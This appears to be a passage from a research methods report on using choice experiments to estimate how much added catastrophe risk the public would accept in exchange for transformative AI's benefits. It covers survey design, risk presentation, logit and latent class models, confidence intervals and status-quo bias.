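Finally, respondents need to know whether the stated risk already accounts for safety measures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* added the word "unimpeded" to a survey question about future AI advances, presumably so that people would imagine that nobody restrains AI development. Without such guidance, some respondents in a choice experiment might assume that regulation would reduce a stated 3% risk. Researchers can tell respondents that the figure already takes precautions into account.

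### The world without transformative AI

The simplest status quo keeps the world as it is today, so incomes, diseases and jobs in 2050 would be the same as now. This is easy to describe, but few people expect the world to stay the same for decades, and respondents may add the improvements they expect without telling the researcher.

A status-quo option that continues present trends is more believable, and it makes the benefits of AI smaller. If household incomes grow by 2% a year, they will reach about 1.6 times today's level by 2050. An AI future with twice today's income would leave people only about a quarter richer than under the status quo.

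AI is already developing rapidly, so respondents who read that things will continue as they are may imagine increasingly capable AI, which is the future they are supposed to compare with the status quo. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts whether AI progress should be accelerated, maintained, slowed down or paused. Voters were more inclined than experts to slow it down. Maintaining progress keeps the present policy, while pausing it keeps the present technology, so a choice experiment has to specify which of these is the status quo.

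The third definition keeps today's AI in use and stops the development of anything more capable, while other trends continue. This seems the best of the three because it describes an alternative to transformative AI that governments could try to bring about. Its main weakness is that some respondents won't believe a halt would last, so researchers have to test for this disbelief. Stopping at today's AI would also leave some AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a world where progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, compared with 10% if progress is rapid.

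Under any of these definitions, researchers also have to decide whether to mention wars, pandemics and other dangers. If the scenarios omit these dangers, respondents will supply their own estimates of the risk, which can be high. In two surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median American gave a 5% chance of human extinction this century and the median Chinese respondent gave 15%, although the difference was not statistically significant. These estimates are also unstable. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to weigh probabilities and consequences lowered the median from 12% to 5%.

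Calling the status quo perfectly safe would contradict what many people believe. In a 2023 YouGov poll described by Rethink Priorities (2024), respondents could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change, and only 17% AI or robots. Calling the status quo safe would also give it the added appeal of certainty.

It is better to state a baseline risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and a 10% chance of one related to AI. Subtracting one median from the other, which is only an approximation, suggests roughly 5% for all other causes. That is a little under 2% by 2050 if the risk is spread evenly over the years.

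The baseline should have its own row, with the same figure in every column, so that respondents can see that the risk from transformative AI is additional. A fixed baseline leaves out the possibility that AI would make other catastrophes less likely, for example by speeding up vaccine development, or more likely, by making weapons easier to build. Researchers who want to include such effects can let the baseline vary between the options, but they would then need more questions and a clearer explanation. They will also need the baseline figure to convert the answers into a maximum acceptable risk.

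### Choosing the risks and showing them

The risks in the questions should extend from below the likely indifference point to well above it, but existing evidence gives little idea where that point is. Many participants in the pill experiment refused even a one-in-a-billion risk of death, whereas standard economic values suggest a far higher limit. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. At that rate, an extra $50,000 a year for 20 years would make up for a 10% risk of extinction. The 10% figure is probably too high, since extra money is worth less to people as they get richer.

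With so much uncertainty, the levels have to cover a wide range, such as 0, 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The zero level identifies people who would reject even a safe AI future. With evenly spaced levels, such as 0, 6%, 12% and so on up to 30%, researchers would learn almost nothing about people whose limit is 1%.

Many people find it hard to compare risks this small from numbers alone. Surveys often address this by using frequencies, such as 3 in 100. The denominator should stay the same throughout the survey. Stefania Pighin and colleagues showed in 2011 that people judge a risk written as "1 in 12" to be larger than the same risk written as "10 in 120". If the survey switched from "1 in 1,000" to "3 in 100", part of the change in people's answers could come from the format. With a fixed denominator, these risks become 1 in 1,000 and 30 in 1,000.

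Researchers should also avoid describing one option as ten times riskier than another. In an experiment summarised in *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention*, people who were given their risk of heart disease as a ratio thought it was higher and worried more than people who were given a percentage.

An icon array is a grid of small symbols, some coloured to show the size of a risk. People often understand and remember risks better with an icon array than with numbers in text alone, according to *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, although one clinical study found that adding an array made exact figures harder to recall. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised survey, participants read the risk correctly most often when it was shown as a grid of 100 human figures.

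Bar graphs sometimes work better than icon arrays. A study cited in *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* found that people enrolled in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs. Another, cited in *Improving bone mineral density reporting to patients with an illustration*, found that people identified risks above 10% more accurately from bar graphs.

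For an AI survey, the grid still seems preferable. A risk of 0.1% would be almost invisible as a bar, but it is one coloured square in a grid of 1,000. The grid also shows the 999 cases without a catastrophe, which matters because people see a risk as larger when they are shown only the number of bad outcomes. The exact frequency can appear beside the grid. *Risk communication formats for low probability events*, a small study of patients, suggested that people may prefer such combined formats when risks are small.

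However, all of these studies concern medical risks, where each symbol stands for a person, whereas in an AI survey each symbol has to stand for a possible future. A respondent who sees 30 coloured human figures among 1,000 could easily conclude that AI will certainly kill 3% of people. Plain squares are therefore better than human figures, even though human figures did well in the birth survey. Before the first choice, researchers should also ask each respondent what the squares mean.

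A risk ladder places the new risk on a scale beside familiar ones, such as dying in a car accident. In 2001, Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham reported that a ladder with a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the risk, helped people adjust how much they would pay according to the size of the risk reduction. A picture made of thousands of dots also helped. But in 1994, Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and Paul Miller found that people felt more threatened by a household hazard when it appeared higher on the ladder, even if the risk was the same. Most familiar risks also affect one person at a time, so comparing them with a global catastrophe could make the catastrophe seem ordinary. A ladder is more useful in the introduction, to explain what 0.1% means, than in the choice questions.

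### Combining the levels into questions

The levels listed above can form 1,296 AI futures, and researchers have to select a few carefully. If high incomes always came with high risks, they couldn't tell whether a respondent had rejected the risk or didn't care about the money.

D-efficiency is a common measure of how well a selection works. In its simplest form, it is |X′X|^(1/K)/N, where X is a table of the levels written as numbers, N is the number of options in the table, and K is the number of weights to estimate. It rises when the levels vary widely and independently of one another, which makes the estimated weights more precise. Brauner's software searches for a good selection by coordinate exchange. It changes one level in one option, keeps the change if it raises the D-efficiency, and continues through the other levels until no single change raises it further.

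This simple measure ignores what people prefer. A question gives little information if nearly everyone answers it the same way, as they would if it paired a small gain with a 30% risk of catastrophe. Once researchers have a rough idea of people's preferences, they can choose more questions in which the options are about equally attractive. They should keep a few questions with very low and very high risks to identify people who make the same choice whatever the risk.

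About ten questions per person is reasonable. The researchers could write 60 questions, divide them into six sets of ten, and give each respondent one set in random order. The questions should be in tables, although Brauner warns that tables may lead people to judge each row separately and ignore some rows. Prose or pictures can present a future more as a whole, but they add details that might influence the choice. Giving everyone the same short description of life with transformative AI in the introduction avoids that problem.

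Researchers can show the status quo beside two AI futures and ask people to pick one of the three. The British arthritis survey used this layout, and few people always chose no treatment. In an AI survey, a much larger share could always choose the status quo, and their answers would not show which AI futures they disliked least. Researchers can instead ask first which of two AI futures is better, and then whether the respondent would choose that one over the status quo. Every respondent then provides information about the attributes, but people who have just picked an AI future may feel committed to it. Asking in two steps still seems better, with a random part of the sample seeing all three options at once as a check.

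The pilot study should begin with about a dozen interviews in which people think aloud as they answer. These can show whether people mistake the squares for deaths or imagine that the halt would end after a year. A test with 100 to 200 people can then provide rough weights for choosing better questions. It can also show whether the risks are in the right range. The range needs higher risks if most people still choose the AI future at 30%, and lower ones if most refuse it at 0.1%.

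Brauner's software bases its suggested sample size for the main survey on a rule of thumb by the market researcher Bryan Orme. The minimum number of people is 500 × c/(t × a), where c is the largest number of levels of any attribute, t is the number of questions per person and a is the number of options in each question. With six levels of risk, ten questions and two AI futures in each, the minimum is 150 people.

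That is too few to locate a risk limit. In the earlier invented example, the limit was about 3%, and the share choosing the AI future fell by 13 percentage points as the risk rose from 2% to 5%. With 150 people, the margin of error for a share near one half would be about 8 percentage points. At that rate of decline, 8 points corresponds to almost 2 points of risk, so the limit could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. With 1,000 people, the margin would shrink to about 0.7 points of risk. Asking each person several questions improves the precision somewhat, but less than adding new respondents would. Two definitions of catastrophe and two of the status quo make four versions of the survey, which would require about 4,000 people at 1,000 each.

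Schubert and colleagues recruited their British participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants' average age was 37, and only 35% were women. Such a sample is adequate for comparing two wordings, but estimating what the public would accept requires a random sample of the population. Including older people is especially important because they have fewer years left to enjoy the benefits.

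### One complete question

Before the first question, respondents might read the following introduction.

> Imagine that the world can stop developing AI more capable than today's, or go on to develop AI that changes life as much as the industrial revolution did. The choice affects everyone, and nobody can opt out. A "catastrophe" is an event, such as a new disease, that kills one in ten people in the world within five years. The survivors rebuild. The chances below cover the whole period from now until 2050 and already take safety measures into account. After 2050, neither choice brings any further danger of catastrophe.

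They would then see a table like this one. The first step shows only the two AI futures, and the second adds the status quo.

| In 2050 | AI development stops | AI future A | AI future B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your household's income, after tax and state support | 1.6 times today's | 2 times today's | 3 times today's |
| Health | Cures for a few more diseases | Cures for nearly all of today's fatal diseases | Cures for half of today's fatal diseases |
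| Paid work | Available to nearly everyone who wants it | Available to half of those who want it | Available to one in ten of those who want it |
| Gap between rich and poor | As today | As today | Larger |
| Major decisions | People can overrule AI systems | People can overrule AI systems | People can overrule AI systems |
| Chance of a catastrophe caused by new AI | None | 30 in 1,000 (3%) | 100 in 1,000 (10%) |
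| Chance of a catastrophe from other causes, including today's AI | 20 in 1,000 (2%) | 20 in 1,000 (2%) | 20 in 1,000 (2%) |

*Step 1: Which AI future is better for the world, A or B?*

*Step 2: Would you choose that future, or would you stop AI development?*

A respondent who prefers A to B, and then chooses A over stopping AI development, would accept an additional 3% risk of catastrophe in exchange for many more cures and an income a quarter higher than it would otherwise be, despite the loss of jobs. The total risk of catastrophe rises from 2% to almost 5%, and the respondent's own chance of dying in one rises from 0.2% to about 0.5%.

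If the researchers remove the last row and use the first column to describe the frozen present, with today's income and health and no risk of catastrophe, a respondent who chooses A still accepts a 3% risk, but in return for twice the income and a larger improvement in health. That choice is weaker evidence of a high risk tolerance. The frozen present would not necessarily produce a higher limit, because the larger benefits should attract more people to the AI future while the absence of risk should attract more people to the status quo. Only a comparison between random groups can show which effect is stronger.

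Rejecting A also means something different in each version. A person who rejects it in the original version would stop AI development and accept the world that follows. In the frozen version, the same choice shows that the person prefers life as it is today, but they may not want to stop AI if incomes and medicine are going to change anyway. A government considering a halt could learn much more from the original version.

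## Estimating the model and converting it into a risk level

A completed survey gives researchers thousands of choices. To turn these into a risk limit, they need a statistical model.

### From choices to weights

The usual tool is the logit model, which turns random utility theory into a formula. It starts with V, the predictable part of an AI future's value:

V = a + b·x − c·p

Here, p is the added risk of catastrophe in percentage points, and c is the weight people put on each point. The term b·x covers all the other attributes. For each one, the researcher multiplies the difference between the AI future and the status quo by the weight people put on it, then adds up the results. The status-quo constant, a, is negative if people lean towards the present and positive if they lean towards AI.

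The status quo has a value of 0. This is only a reference point, because choices depend on the difference in value between the options.

Someone chooses the AI future if its total value, including the unpredictable part, is higher than the status quo's. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, recount McFadden's proof that a logistic formula can describe such choices. If the unpredictable parts follow a lopsided bell curve known as the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing the AI future is

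P = 1/(1 + e^(−V))

where e is about 2.718. A V of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%, while −1 gives 27%. There is no deep psychological reason to use the Gumbel curve. It makes the formula simple, and an ordinary bell curve usually leads to almost the same conclusions. A computer then searches for the weights that make the respondents' actual choices as probable as possible.

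When respondents see two AI futures and the status quo together, the probability of choosing future A is e^(V_A)/(1 + e^(V_A) + e^(V_B)). The 1 in the denominator is the status quo's term, e^0, because its utility is set to 0. If all three options are equally good, a third of people choose the status quo, so a 50% share doesn't indicate indifference in a three-option question.

In the two-step question, someone who prefers A to B, and then prefers the status quo to A, has ranked all three options. The probability of this ranking is the probability of choosing the status quo from all three, multiplied by the probability of choosing A over B. A researcher who analysed the second step as a fresh comparison between A and the status quo would overestimate how much people like AI futures in general, because people have just picked A partly for reasons the survey does not record, and those reasons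 still count in its favour.

The weights have no natural unit. If respondents answer less consistently, all the weights shrink together, because the unpredictable part matters more by comparison. *Measuring the Value of Mortality Risk Reductions in Turkey*, a choice experiment on paying to reduce the risk of death, gives an example. Its constant belongs to the status quo, so a negative value means that people favoured change. The constant was −9.3 in Kutahya-Tavsanli and −5.2 in Ankara. But the weight on price was also almost twice as large in Kutahya-Tavsanli, and dividing the constant by the price weight gives about 850 units of money in both places. People in Kutahya-Tavsanli were not much keener on change, and probably just answered more consistently.

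### Solving for the acceptable risk

At the indifference point, V equals 0. Solving for the risk gives the maximum acceptable risk, p*:

p* = (a + b·x)/c

Suppose a survey produces the following weights, which are invented, and that each percentage point of catastrophe risk has a weight of −0.10.

| | Weight | Equivalent in points of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Status-quo constant | −0.8 | −8 |
| Higher income | +0.6 | +6 |
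| Better health | +0.9 | +9 |
| Job losses | −0.5 | −5 |
| Total | +0.2 | +2 |

The maximum acceptable risk is 0.2/0.10, or 2%. At zero risk, 55% of people would choose this AI future, and at a 10% risk, 31% would.

The 2% limit comes from a small difference between large numbers, so a modest change in any of them can alter it greatly. If the constant were −0.3 instead of −0.8, the limit would be 7%, even though people's preferences about income, health, jobs and catastrophe hadn't changed. Researchers therefore have to test whether a large constant reflects a real preference or comes from the way people answer surveys.

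Medical studies often calculate risk limits without the constant. In the British arthritis survey, Veldwijk and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.05 for each point of arthritis risk and 0.14 for each point of serious infection risk. Multiplying 0.05 by the 40-point reduction in arthritis risk and dividing by 0.14 gives about 14 points, matching their published limit of 14.0. The limit is for a choice between a more effective treatment and a less effective one, so the constant for having no treatment cancels out.

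A limit for AI has to include the constant. A survey of 419 heart-failure patients, which Fairchild and colleagues reanalysed, shows how much difference this can make. The constant, which is the value of having a device rather than no device, was 7.28 on a scale where the greatest improvement in physical functioning was worth 10. Without counting the constant, patients would accept 9.7 more percentage points of risk of dying within 30 days for the smallest improvement from the worst level of functioning. Including it would more than double that limit, on the rough assumption that patients' dislike of risk keeps growing at the same rate.

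Researchers also have to keep the effects of the listed attributes out of the constant. In the model that Veldwijk and colleagues describe, the value of no treatment consists only of a constant of −3.60. But people without treatment had a 60% chance of developing arthritis, and at 0.05 per percentage point, aversion to that risk accounts for 3.0 of the 3.60. The same problem would arise in an AI survey if the status quo offered 1.6 times today's income and the researcher entered an AI income of 2 times today's as a doubling, rather than as a 25% gain over the status quo.

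### Adding the baseline risk

The formula gives the added risk, because p is the difference in risk between the AI future and the status quo. If the status quo has a 1% baseline risk of catastrophe, people in the example would accept 2 more percentage points, for a total of about 3%. A regulator setting a limit on the danger from AI needs the 2-point figure, because the total includes the baseline risk.

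Total risk and added risk are easy to confuse. Suppose the researcher enters the total risk for each AI future but omits the 1% for the status quo. The estimated constant will then change from −0.8 to −0.7 to offset the missing risk, and the formula will give 3%. This is the correct total risk, but reading it as the added risk would overstate what people accept from AI by half.

The total is also useful if AI would make other catastrophes less likely. If AI reduced the risk from other causes from 1% to 0.4%, people could accept a 2.6% risk from AI and still face a total of 3%. This assumes that they mind a catastrophe equally whatever its cause. If they find death caused by a machine worse than death in a natural pandemic, the model would need separate weights for the two risks.

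A survey may also include a second danger, such as a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. Suppose people would accept a 2% risk of mass death alone or a 4% risk of losing control alone. If every percentage point of a given danger counts equally, they could accept half of each together, a 1% risk of mass death and a 2% risk of losing control. Fairchild and colleagues show that this calculation doesn't hold when the weight on a point of risk changes as the risk rises.

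### How precise is the answer?

Because every weight is estimated from a sample, the risk limit needs a confidence interval. An estimate's standard error is its typical distance from the true value due to sampling. In the example, suppose the numerator, 0.2, has a standard error of 0.12, and the risk weight, 0.10, has a standard error of 0.01. For simplicity, we assume the sampling errors in the two numbers are unrelated.

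The delta method approximates the standard error of the ratio by treating the ratio as a straight line near the estimate:

SE(p*) = (1/c) × √(SE_n² + p*² × SE_c² − 2 × p* × cov)

SE_n and SE_c are the standard errors of the numerator and the risk weight, and cov is their covariance, which measures how much their errors vary together. *The effect of HIV prevention products on incentives to supply condomless commercial sex* used the same formula to find the uncertainty in how much more South African sex workers would charge for sex without a condom. With the numbers above, the standard error is 10 × √(0.0144 + 0.0004), or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 2%, from about −0.4% to 4.4%.

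A negative acceptable risk means that people would accept an AI future only if AI reduced the risk of catastrophe below the baseline. Because the interval includes negative values, the results can't rule out that the typical respondent would refuse transformative AI at any added risk. Cutting the interval off at zero would hide that possibility.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the numerator, so knowing the risk weight exactly would barely change the standard error. Adding more comparisons with the status quo would reduce it most, because they help estimate the constant, which is part of the numerator. The calculation also has to account for each person answering several questions, or the interval will be too narrow.

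The Krinsky–Robb method uses simulation instead of the straight-line approximation. It draws thousands of sets of weights from the range that the estimates and their errors allow, calculates p* for each set, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Treatment preferences of adults and adolescents with alopecia areata*, a study of a hair-loss disease, used 10,000 draws to find the uncertainty in how important each attribute was, but used the delta method for the risk limits. In the AI example, Krinsky–Robb gives an interval of about −0.4% to 4.5%. The upper end is slightly further from 2% because a risk weight below the estimate raises the ratio more than a weight equally far above it lowers the ratio.

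Fieller's method finds the values of p* that are compatible with the data. To test a proposed limit, such as 4%, the researcher calculates the numerator minus 4 times the risk weight and checks whether the result differs significantly from zero. The interval contains every limit for which the difference is not significant. Here, it also runs from about −0.4% to 4.5%.

The methods differ much more when the survey provides only weak evidence that risk affects choices. If the standard error of the risk weight were 0.06 instead of 0.01, the delta method would still give a finite interval, about −1.3% to 5.3%, while Fieller's method would give no upper limit. Fieller's result is better because the data would be compatible with people not caring about the risk, and such people would accept any amount of it. Researchers should use Fieller's method as a check whenever the risk weight is less than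 about three times its standard error.

Software will calculate a ratio even when the ratio is meaningless. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had language models choose between hotel rooms. Several smaller models tended to pick the first room whatever it offered, and some estimates implied that they preferred higher prices. The researchers left those models out of the main analysis. If the estimates from a survey about AI imply that people like catastrophe risk, the researcher should likewise look for a problem with the answers or the statistical model before calculating a risk limit.

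### When a catastrophe takes the benefits with it

The formula p* = (a + b·x)/c assumes that a catastrophe adds the same amount of harm however good the AI future is. Fairchild and colleagues make this assumption in their derivation, where a patient gets a treatment's benefits in any case and, with probability p, also suffers a side effect. This is reasonable for a side effect such as a rash, but someone who dies in an AI catastrophe also loses the doubled income and the cures.

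Expected utility theory can account for this loss, as it does in the standard gamble. Let U_now be the value of the status quo, U_good the value of the AI future if all goes well, and U_catastrophe the value of the catastrophe. At the indifference point,

(1 − p*) × U_good + p* × U_catastrophe = U_now

which gives

p* = (U_good − U_now)/(U_good − U_catastrophe)

In this model, the acceptable risk is the gain from a successful AI future divided by the fall from that future to catastrophe. That fall equals the same gain plus the fall from the present to catastrophe. Larger benefits therefore increase both the gain and the potential loss, so the acceptable risk rises more slowly than in the additive model.

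In the invented example, the gain is 0.2 and the risk weight is 0.10 per percentage point, or 10 for a 100% risk of catastrophe. If the fall from the present to catastrophe is 9.8, both formulas give 2%. The table keeps that fall the same and increases the gain.

| Gain from a successful AI future | Additive model | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% |
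| 5 | 50% | 34% |
| 12 | 120% | 55% |

The additive model is a good approximation when the gain is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, which is also when the acceptable risk is low. For very large benefits, it can produce an impossible acceptable risk, such as 120%. It works better for the catastrophe that kills one in ten people than for extinction, provided the survivors keep most of the benefits.

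Researchers don't have to choose between the two in advance, because they can add a term that multiplies risk by benefits, which lets the weight on risk depend on the benefits. Veldwijk and colleagues found a significant effect of this kind. Their weights imply that a percentage point of infection risk counted about twice as much when the treatment left people with a 10% chance of arthritis as when it left them with a 40% chance. This would make sense if people with a better treatment feel they have more to lose. An infection would seldom take away the whole benefit, as a catastrophe would, so the effect should be stronger in an AI survey. Leaving out the term would then overstate the limit on acceptable risk for the most attractive futures.

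### Does every point of risk count equally?

Both versions so far treat risk as linear, so an increase from 0% to 1% counts as much as one from 20% to 21%. Expected utility theory requires this because both increases add the same chance of disaster. But people may not weigh them equally, as the refusals of a one-in-a-billion pill suggest.

Fairchild and colleagues provide invented weights for three possible patterns. In each, raising the risk from 0% to 15% lowers an option's value by 7.5. If every percentage point counts equally, people would accept a risk of up to 10% in exchange for a benefit worth 5. If the early points count least, they would accept up to 11.9%, and if the early points count most, only 4.5%. The highest limit is more than twice the lowest, even though the benefit and the total loss in value at 15% are the same in all three patterns.

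A logarithmic model, which replaces c·p with c·ln(p), is a common way to give the early points more weight. Each tenfold increase in risk has the same effect, so going from 0.1% to 1% matters as much as going from 1% to 10%. This may describe people who notice that a risk has grown tenfold but pay little attention to how many points were added.

The logarithmic model has two drawbacks for measuring risk tolerance. It can't handle a risk of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Its formula for the highest acceptable risk, p* = e^((a + b·x)/c), also always gives a positive number, even if nearly everyone refuses every risk. Researchers can reduce both problems by using ln(1 + p) and adding a separate weight for the step from no risk to any risk. This weight is useful in a survey about catastrophe because it measures people's objection to taking any such risk at all.

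A more flexible approach estimates a separate weight for each risk level in the survey and draws straight lines between them. The heart-failure study did this, and the results fit no simple pattern. On a scale where full recovery of physical functioning was worth 10, raising the risk of death from 1% to 2% reduced an option's value to patients by only 0.36. Each percentage point reduced it by about 1.1 between 2% and 4%, and by about 0.65 between 7% and 10%. Some of this unevenness is probably sampling error, since the reduction between 1% and 2% was not clearly different from zero.

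*Eliciting benefit-risk preferences and probability-weighted utility using choice-format conjoint analysis* (Van Houtven, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) used choices by 570 Crohn's disease patients to estimate how much weight people give a stated probability when they decide. In an AI survey, this would help to separate people who think catastrophe is especially terrible from those who treat a 0.1% chance as if it were much larger.

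The choice of pattern can change a policy decision even when the estimated risk limits are similar. Gonzalez and Boeri (2021), in *The impact of the risk functional form assumptions on maximum acceptable risk measures*, compared several patterns using 187 people's answers about cancer treatments. The limits differed only slightly and their ranges overlapped, but some treatments could still be acceptable under one pattern and unacceptable under another. Researchers should therefore choose the main model before seeing the results, and also report the results from the alternatives.

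Benefits can be nonlinear too. In *Patient Benefit-Risk Tradeoffs for Radioactive Iodine-Refractory Differentiated Thyroid Cancer Treatments*, the value of an extra month without the cancer getting worse depended on how many months patients already had. Similarly, going from double to triple today's income may be worth less than doubling it, so an AI survey should estimate a separate weight for each income level.

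The models' estimates diverge rapidly outside the range of risks that respondents saw. Suppose a survey shows risks only up to 10%, and 70% of people choose the AI future at a 1% risk and 60% at a 10% risk. A linear model fitted to these two shares puts the indifference point at about 18%, while a logarithmic model puts it at about 83%. We can't tell from the data which is right, because nobody was asked about risks above 10%.

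The heart-failure survey showed risks of death up to 10%, but the limit for the greatest improvement was 13.2 percentage points above the 1% baseline, which is outside the range shown. Fairchild and colleagues reported anything beyond 20% as "above 20%". An AI survey that shows risks up to 30% should likewise report any higher limit as "above 30%".

### People who differ

A mixed logit model lets the weights vary from person to person, whereas the model so far has used one set for everyone. The researcher assumes each weight follows some distribution, such as a bell curve, and estimates that distribution's average and spread. Because each respondent answers several questions, the model can separate lasting differences between people from one person's inconsistency. No simple formula gives the probability of a person's choices, so a computer draws many possible sets of weights and averages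 the resulting probabilities. The Turkish study used 1,000 draws.

This flexibility makes the risk limit harder to calculate, because the limit is a ratio whose denominator now varies from person to person. Suppose the numerator is 0.2 for everyone and the risk weight follows a bell curve with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Someone with a risk weight of 0.01 has a limit of 20%. At 0.001 the limit is 200%, and at −0.001 it is −200%. Few people have weights so close to zero, but their limits are so extreme that the average never converges, however many draws the computer makes.

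The British arthritis survey illustrates the problem. Its limit of 14.0 points for serious infection, calculated from average weights, has a 95% interval from 10.9 to 17.1. When Veldwijk and colleagues instead calculated a limit for each person and took the average, they got 20.6, with an interval from −28.9 to 70.1. The infection weight had a mean of −0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If the weights follow a bell curve, these figures imply, implausibly, that about 18% of people prefer a higher risk of infection.

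One solution is to hold the denominator constant across people. The Turkish study did this by giving price the same weight for everyone and letting the weight on the size of the risk reduction vary, so their ratio was well behaved. In an AI survey, the denominator is the weight on catastrophe. Fixing it would assume that everyone dislikes catastrophe equally and that people differ only in how much they value the benefits and the status quo, which is hard to accept in a study of risk tolerance.

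A lognormal distribution for the risk weight contains only positive numbers, so it rules out people who prefer a higher risk of catastrophe. It still allows weights very close to zero, which produce a few enormous limits. If the logarithm of the risk weight has a standard deviation of 1.5, the average limit is about three times the median. The median is much safer to report because it does not depend on the size of the largest limits.

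Researchers can also estimate the distribution of limits directly. They rewrite the model as V = c × (m − p), where m is a person's limit, and choose a distribution for m. *logitr* (2022), a guide to statistical software, describes the equivalent method for the amounts people are willing to pay. Estimating limits directly avoids dividing one varying weight by another, but it does not make the answer less dependent on assumptions, because the researcher still has to guess the shape of the distribution. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) shows that when the two methods disagree, it is because they assume different distributions.

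A latent class model divides respondents into a small number of groups, each with its own weights. The researcher doesn't know who belongs to which group, so they estimate the groups' sizes and weights together from the answers. Carroll and colleagues found their large group of ethically disengaged people this way. Everyone in a group has the same weights, so each group has one limit. The ratio is stable as long as the group's risk weight is clearly different from zero.

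A latent class model seems the best main model for an AI survey, because one class can consist of people who refuse every risk. They may look at the catastrophe row first and reject any risk above zero, without considering the benefits. Cao and colleagues simulated five decision rules, including a similar one in which people decide by the most important attribute on which the options differ noticeably. More flexible machine-learning models generally predicted the simulated choices better than logistic regression did. A researcher could use such a model to check the latent classes by raising the risk until the predicted choice changes.

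The groups may differ in more than their attitudes to risk. Veldwijk and colleagues found five classes, and self-rated numeracy was the only characteristic they tested that predicted membership. In a separate comparison, people with low self-rated numeracy would accept an additional 6.1 points of infection risk, while those with high self-rated numeracy would accept 15.8. The intervals for these two estimates do not overlap, although Veldwijk and colleagues write that the intervals for all such subgroups do. A group that looks cautious may partly consist of people who found the percentages confusing.

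People can also differ in how consistently they answer, and less consistent answers shrink all of a person's weights by the same proportion. Because the risk limit is a ratio of weights, an inconsistent person can have the same limit as a consistent one, but a latent class model may still place them in different groups. Of the 28 choice experiments reviewed in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, 20 looked for differences in preferences, but only one reported differences in consistency.

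Researchers can calculate a limit for each person, as Boeri, McMichael and colleagues (2018) did for doctors in *Physician-specific maximum acceptable risk in personalized medicine*. But with only ten answers per person, such estimates depend heavily on what the model assumes about everyone else. This may be one reason the individual limits that Sutphin and colleagues compared so often disagreed.

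### The mean, the median and the halfway mark

Suppose a latent class model estimates that 30% of the public would accept no added risk, 50% would accept up to 1%, and 20% would accept up to 15%. The mean limit is 3.5%, but only 20% of people would accept that much. The median limit is 1%, which 70% of people would accept, though 80% would refuse a risk just above it.

The mean depends heavily on the most tolerant group, whose limit is also the hardest to measure. If that group would accept 30% instead of 15%, the mean rises to 6.5% and the median stays at 1%. The median is more informative for a decision that applies to everyone, although using it leaves open whether a majority may impose a risk on those who refuse it. Studies should report the full distribution alongside the median, because a median of 1% could also describe a public in which everyone's limit was close to 1%.

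The risk at which half the respondents choose the AI future can differ from the median limit if people answer inconsistently and their inconsistencies don't cancel out. Suppose the people who accept no risk always choose the status quo, and the most tolerant 20% almost always choose AI at low risks. At a 1% risk, the middle 50% are indifferent and split evenly. The share choosing AI is then about 45% (half of 50% plus nearly all of 20%), even though the median limit is 1%.

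The risk at which the share reaches 50% depends on how consistently the middle group chooses. If each percentage point of risk has a weight of 1 for this group, the share reaches 50% at a risk of about 0.6%; if the weight is 0.5, it reaches 50% at about 0.2%. At a weight of 0.3, the share is below 50% even at zero risk, so the public would appear to reject a perfectly safe AI future. Yet in all three cases, 70% of people would accept a 1% risk. Researchers should therefore calculate each group's limit first, then find the median from those limits and the group sizes.

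## Testing whether the answers can be trusted

The confidence interval around a risk limit covers only sampling error. It could be just as narrow if half the respondents had ignored the stated risks and relied on their own forecasts. Researchers have to plan tests for such problems before the survey starts, because most require giving different versions of a question to random groups.

### How much a label can move the limit

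People choose an option more often when it describes how things already are. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a series of hypothetical decisions. One was how to invest an inheritance. Some students read that they had inherited a sum of money, and others that much of it was already in one of the investments, which they could change at almost no cost. Across all the decisions, if a share N of students chose an option under neutral wording, about 0.17 + 0.83N chose it when it was the status quo, and about 0.83N when another option was. For an option that half the students chose under neutral wording, those shares are about 59% and 41%.

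Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the decisions in two experiments with just over 300 Americans each. They found status quo bias in three of the four, including the choice of investments, but not in a choice between car colours.

The table applies Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations to the invented shares used earlier to explain the indifference point, on the assumption that those shares came from a question with neutral labels.

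| Chance of catastrophe | Choose AI, neutral labels | Choose AI, world without it is the status quo | Choose AI, AI future is the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 66% | 83% |
| 1% | 60% | 50% | 67% |
| 2% | 55% | 46% | 63% |
| 5% | 42% | 35% | 52% |
| 20% | 15% | 12% | 29% |
| Risk at which half choose AI | About 3% | About 1% | About 6% |

The last column matters because AI development is already under way. If the question offers to stop it, some respondents will see continuing as the status quo and stopping as the change, so status-quo bias can raise the limit as well as lower it. The effect may be smaller than in the table, since Samuelson and Zeckhauser found less bias where people had stronger preferences. Many people feel more strongly about the future of the world than about an imaginary inheritance.

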